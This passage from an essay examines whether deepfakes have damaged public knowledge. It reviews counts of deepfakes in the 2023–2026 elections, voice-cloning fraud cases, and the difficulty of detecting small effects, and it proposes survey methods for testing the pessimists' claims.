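Cavedon-Taylor replies that audio fakes became convincing years ago. In 2019 criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone so well that an employee of a British energy company, who knew him, transferred $243,000. He also thinks near-perfect fakes are good enough to deceive people, because they glance at a clip on a small screen and pass it on, and corrections spread less well than the original. A fake can also harm a candidate even if nobody believes it, through the associations that Harris describes.

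The fraud shows less than he suggests. The criminals had to fool one person for the length of a phone call, while someone who wants to swing an election usually has to fool thousands, many of whom will hear a denial. His other replies are better, but they all concern how convincing fakes are. A pessimist might expect the damage only once good fakes are easy to make and plentiful. In 2025 Cavedon-Taylor could still write that making a good fake required specialist knowledge, which is no longer true of short clips.

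### Why political fakes may have done so little

Cavedon-Taylor accepts that deepfakes could disrupt an election, so he has to explain why they haven't. He thinks truth already matters so little in politics that fakes can't make things much worse. Politicians spin, lie and break promises, and many voters hold the political beliefs that suit their friends. Voters are therefore sceptical of political information and aren't much bothered by suspicious clips. Forgers have little reason to put effort into a fake, particularly when a crude meme will create the same association.

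He also draws a darker conclusion, that deepfakes are a reason against making politics more truthful, although other considerations may outweigh it. He calls this conclusion nihilistic. Suppose reformers made politicians more honest, perhaps with better fact-checking and a power for voters to recall those who lie. Voters would begin to trust what they heard about politics, so a deepfake of a candidate committing a crime would shock them, whereas now it is one more oddity. Forgers would then have a reason to make more deepfakes. He presents this as a possibility to prepare for, not a forecast.

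If his explanation is right, the absence of damage is hardly good news, since voters can't lose knowledge they had already stopped getting. But that conclusion assumes that voters who trusted politicians more would also trust clips that accuse them, when they might trust such clips less. Suppose a voter today thinks there is a 10% chance that a rumour of a minister taking a bribe is true, and then sees a video that is ten times as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. She should be about 53% confident. In a country with more honest politicians she might start at 1%, and the same video would leave her about 9% confident. She would have to give the video 11 times as much weight to become as confident as the first voter.

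People might also believe an honest politician who says that a recording is fake. Cavedon-Taylor doubts this, because he thinks that nobody is credible enough to discredit a plausible recording just by denying it, and that it would be rational to investigate whatever she said. That seems right, but it is much better for people to investigate a recording than to be indifferent to whether it is real.

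### What researchers counted in 2023 and 2024

The premise that deepfakes have not affected elections relies on several reviews. They all cover campaigns before May 2025, when video generators that also produce matching speech became widely available.

In *On the way to deep fake democracy*, Łabuz and Nehring (2024) listed 85 major elections due in 2023 or 2024. In December 2023 they searched Google, mostly in English, for reports that mentioned deepfakes together with elections or particular countries. They found cases in 11 countries and concluded that none had decided an election, though they thought two might have had some lesser effect.

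One case was in Turkey, where Muharrem İnce, a presidential candidate with about 5% support, withdrew late in the campaign in response to what the researchers describe as deepfake pornography of him. The other was in Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the main liberal party, seemed to be planning with a journalist to buy votes. Slovakia bans campaigning and reporting for 48 hours before a vote, which made the clip harder to expose. Šimečka's party lost by about five points.

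Five of the 11 countries (the United States, Britain, India, Taiwan and Indonesia) had not yet voted when Łabuz and Nehring did their search, so they couldn't have found an effect on the results there. Cavedon-Taylor cites their work as showing little effect in ten countries besides the United States, but only six of those ten had voted by the time of the search.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each deceptive case, they estimated that making the same content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They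 also cite the News Literacy Project, an American charity, which found that people used cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the 2024 American campaign.

In a well-known case from January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reported that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an impersonator could have recorded the same message. That is true of one message, but 10,000 different messages would cost millions of dollars if an impersonator charged a few hundred dollars for each, compared with $10,000 for voice clones at $1 each.

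Their more important argument is that misinformation is plentiful but few people want it, and those who do mostly agree with it already. Better fakes would therefore compete for the same small audience.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected counts that other groups had made during the elections of 2024:

| Where | What the group examined | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
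| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% |
| United States | Misinformation that the News Literacy Project recorded | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers reviewed | under 1% |
| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by the company Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined.

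The Indian figure is especially useful because the researchers started with viral messages rather than ones already debunked. The other rows give AI's share of the false or doubtful material that checkers looked at, so they don't measure how much such material there was. They all show, though, that people who wanted to mislead voters in 2024 mostly did it without AI.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

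Deepfakes were easier to make by the autumn of 2025, but several of their targets won. In Virginia, John Reid, a Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she turned down his requests for a real debate. Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted a deepfake advertisement against Zohran Mamdani and soon deleted it. Both cases appear in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). In Ireland, a few days before the presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal, but she won easily. These are only a few cases from a year in which more than 100 national elections were due, according to Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025).

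The American midterms of November 2026 are a better test, because campaigns used AI far more than before. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for advertisements that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI. It identified them through news reports, AI disclaimers and AI visuals in the advertising it already monitored. It had found 33 by May and, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), at least 164 by early September, with spending of just under $80 million.

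Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reported that spending on 220 AI-generated advertisements had passed $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a final figure of $187 million and said that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Cavedon-Taylor's question of why hardly anyone was making political deepfakes no longer applies, at least in the United States.

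These figures include some advertisements that are obviously fake, and they probably leave out many that would deceive viewers. Michael Franz, who helps run the Wesleyan Media Project, says in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team can catch obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI, since the federal government and many states don't require labels. One obvious deepfake showed a candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Xinhua describes another in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughs at a card that reads "Death to America".

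Javaid (2026) reported after the vote that the advertising had not worked, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won a Senate seat in Texas. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

The first large American election with cheap, realistic video went by without a visible upset, which considerably strengthens Cavedon-Taylor's second premise. Although Talarico won, he might have won by more without the fakes. His win is also weak evidence about fakes released at the last minute, because Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, as PolitiFact noted in its coverage of the race.

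### Wars and fraud

Outside elections, deepfakes have caused more trouble. In the autumn of 2023 the American broadcaster CBS rejected about 900 videos supposedly from Gaza and announced that it would hire more people to check footage. Łabuz and Nehring take this as evidence that the news media can still keep fakes out if they spend more. It isn't clear how many of the 900 were deepfakes, since an old clip with a false caption would fail the same checks. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, the BBC's verification team found that the three most popular fake videos it had identified had over 100 million views in total. Not everyone who watched them will have believed them, but some viewers were very likely misinformed about the war.

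Distrust of a genuine video may have done harm well before deepfake generators were any good. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, fell ill in October 2018 and disappeared from public life. When the government released a video of him, some people called it a deepfake and took it as a sign that he was dead or incapacitated. Soldiers attempted a coup in January 2019. Łabuz and Nehring say that the rumours caused it. That claim is probably too strong, because Bongo's long absence would have worried people without any video, but the rumours likely made matters worse.

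Voice-cloning fraud is the clearest evidence that deepfakes have given people false beliefs that they then acted on. Thieves used cloned voices to steal from both the British energy company and the bank in Hong Kong. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the firm's chief financial officer, were fakes. Fraud victims eventually notice that the money is gone, but someone who believes a false story about a politician may never learn that it is false.

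Gehringer, Nehring and Łabuz observe in *The Influence of Deep Fakes on Elections* that in Germany, as in many other countries, people have used deepfakes mainly for fraud and non-consensual pornography, not in campaigns. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four financial scams in their database as a separate problem, which is fair in an essay about political misinformation. But fraud is central to the question of knowledge. An employee who heard her director's voice on the telephone used to know who was calling. Now a sensible company makes her ring back on a number she already has, even when the call is genuine. This takes only a few minutes and she still learns who called, but she can no longer find out just by listening.

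### What election results can't show

Cavedon-Taylor argues against pessimism about deepfakes on the grounds that they have not affected elections. The argument works only if damage to public knowledge would show up in election results, and most of it probably wouldn't.

Simon and Altay themselves cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. If advertising, accurate or inaccurate, hardly changes votes, the fact that fakes don't change them either is almost no evidence of what people believe. Suppose 100,000 people in a state believe a fake of a senator taking a bribe. If they had all already decided how to vote, the result will be the same, but they will have a false belief about their senator. PolitiFact quotes Schiff, whose experiments tested the liar's dividend, as saying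 that deepfakes in the 2024 campaign seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties and entrenching false impressions of candidates.

Small effects on votes are also hard to detect. Slovakia's polls moved by about a point in the last days before the 2023 election, and Łabuz and Nehring say that this could be statistical error or could have decided who was able to form a government. For a party with about 20% support, two polls of 1,000 people have to differ by around 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Polls of that size would not reliably detect a fake that shifted one voter in 100, though such a shift could still decide a close race. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces in polling or turnout even if the data were poor. Their argument is convincing for catastrophic effects, but they accept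 that subtler ones could have gone unnoticed.

Counts of deepfakes are also likely to underrepresent the convincing ones, because a deepfake gets into a database only when somebody recognises it. Suppose forgers release 900 clumsy fakes and 100 excellent ones, and fact-checkers catch half of the clumsy ones but only 5% of the excellent ones. Their list will contain 450 clumsy fakes and five excellent ones, so its readers will think that about 1% of fakes are excellent when the true share is 10%. The 95 excellent fakes that the fact-checkers missed may have deceived more people than all the rest.

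An influence operation in 2026 shows how long a deception can go unnoticed, although it used text, not recordings. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. OpenAI discovered the scheme, but no such company would have been watching operatives who ran their own model. Ahmed also reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

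Counts can also be too high. Journalists like stories about deepfakes, and Kapoor and Narayanan found that *WIRED*'s database listed a video with a hired actor as AI-generated. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company NewsGuard had recorded 32 false claims about the midterms by late October, which appeared 432 times across 12 platforms. NewsGuard doesn't say that all of them involved AI, so a reader could easily mistake the total for a count of deepfakes.

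Finally, the past is a poor guide when costs fall this fast. Spending on AI-made political advertisements in the United States rose more than 3,000-fold between the 2024 and 2026 campaigns. Anyone who used the 2024 figure to predict how common these advertisements would be in 2026 would have been badly wrong, though the 2024 results would have been a much better guide to whether they would visibly swing the election.

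### Whether any evidence could count against the pessimists

Optimists can fairly complain that pessimists seem to keep their prediction each time it fails. Commentators feared deepfakes before the 2020 election and again in 2024, and in October 2026 The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) began its warning about the midterms by recalling that 2024 was "supposed to be the 'first AI election'". If pessimists answer each time that the damage was invisible or is still to come, then no evidence could count against their prediction, and it gives us no information about the world. Łabuz and Nehring make the related complaint that nobody has defined an "information apocalypse" clearly enough to test.

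How much the lack of a major election visibly changed by a deepfake should alter anyone's mind depends on what the pessimists predicted. Suppose someone gives pessimism a 50% chance. She thinks there was an 80% chance of such an election by now if pessimism is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. Having seen none, she should be only about 17% confident in pessimism. If she had put the 80% figure at 10% instead, she should still be about 49% confident. So the record is a serious problem for anyone who predicted stolen elections, but hardly one for Fallis. Rini is in between, since she expected the turmoil to be "slow-boiling" but did expect public crises over recordings within about ten years.

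Pessimists can answer the charge that their claim is empty by saying what they expect to observe. Rini's argument implies that genuine recordings will less and less often force powerful people to change their story. They still sometimes do, as when the Israeli military corrected its account of the killings in Rafah after a paramedic's video came out. If such corrections stopped over the next few years while similar recordings continued to appear, Rini would have good evidence for her claim, but if nothing changed, she should give it up.

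Fallis's argument can also be tested by asking people what they believe instead of how they voted. A month after a fake spreads widely, researchers could ask a random sample of the public whether the event it shows took place. They would also ask about a similar, invented event that no fake depicts, because some people say yes to anything. If 12% believed in the faked event and 8% in the invented one, the fake would probably account for about four percentage points. The same survey could count the people who wrongly call genuine videos fake. By repeating it every few months with the most widely shared clips, researchers could track whether the public was losing knowledge, even in years without a close election.
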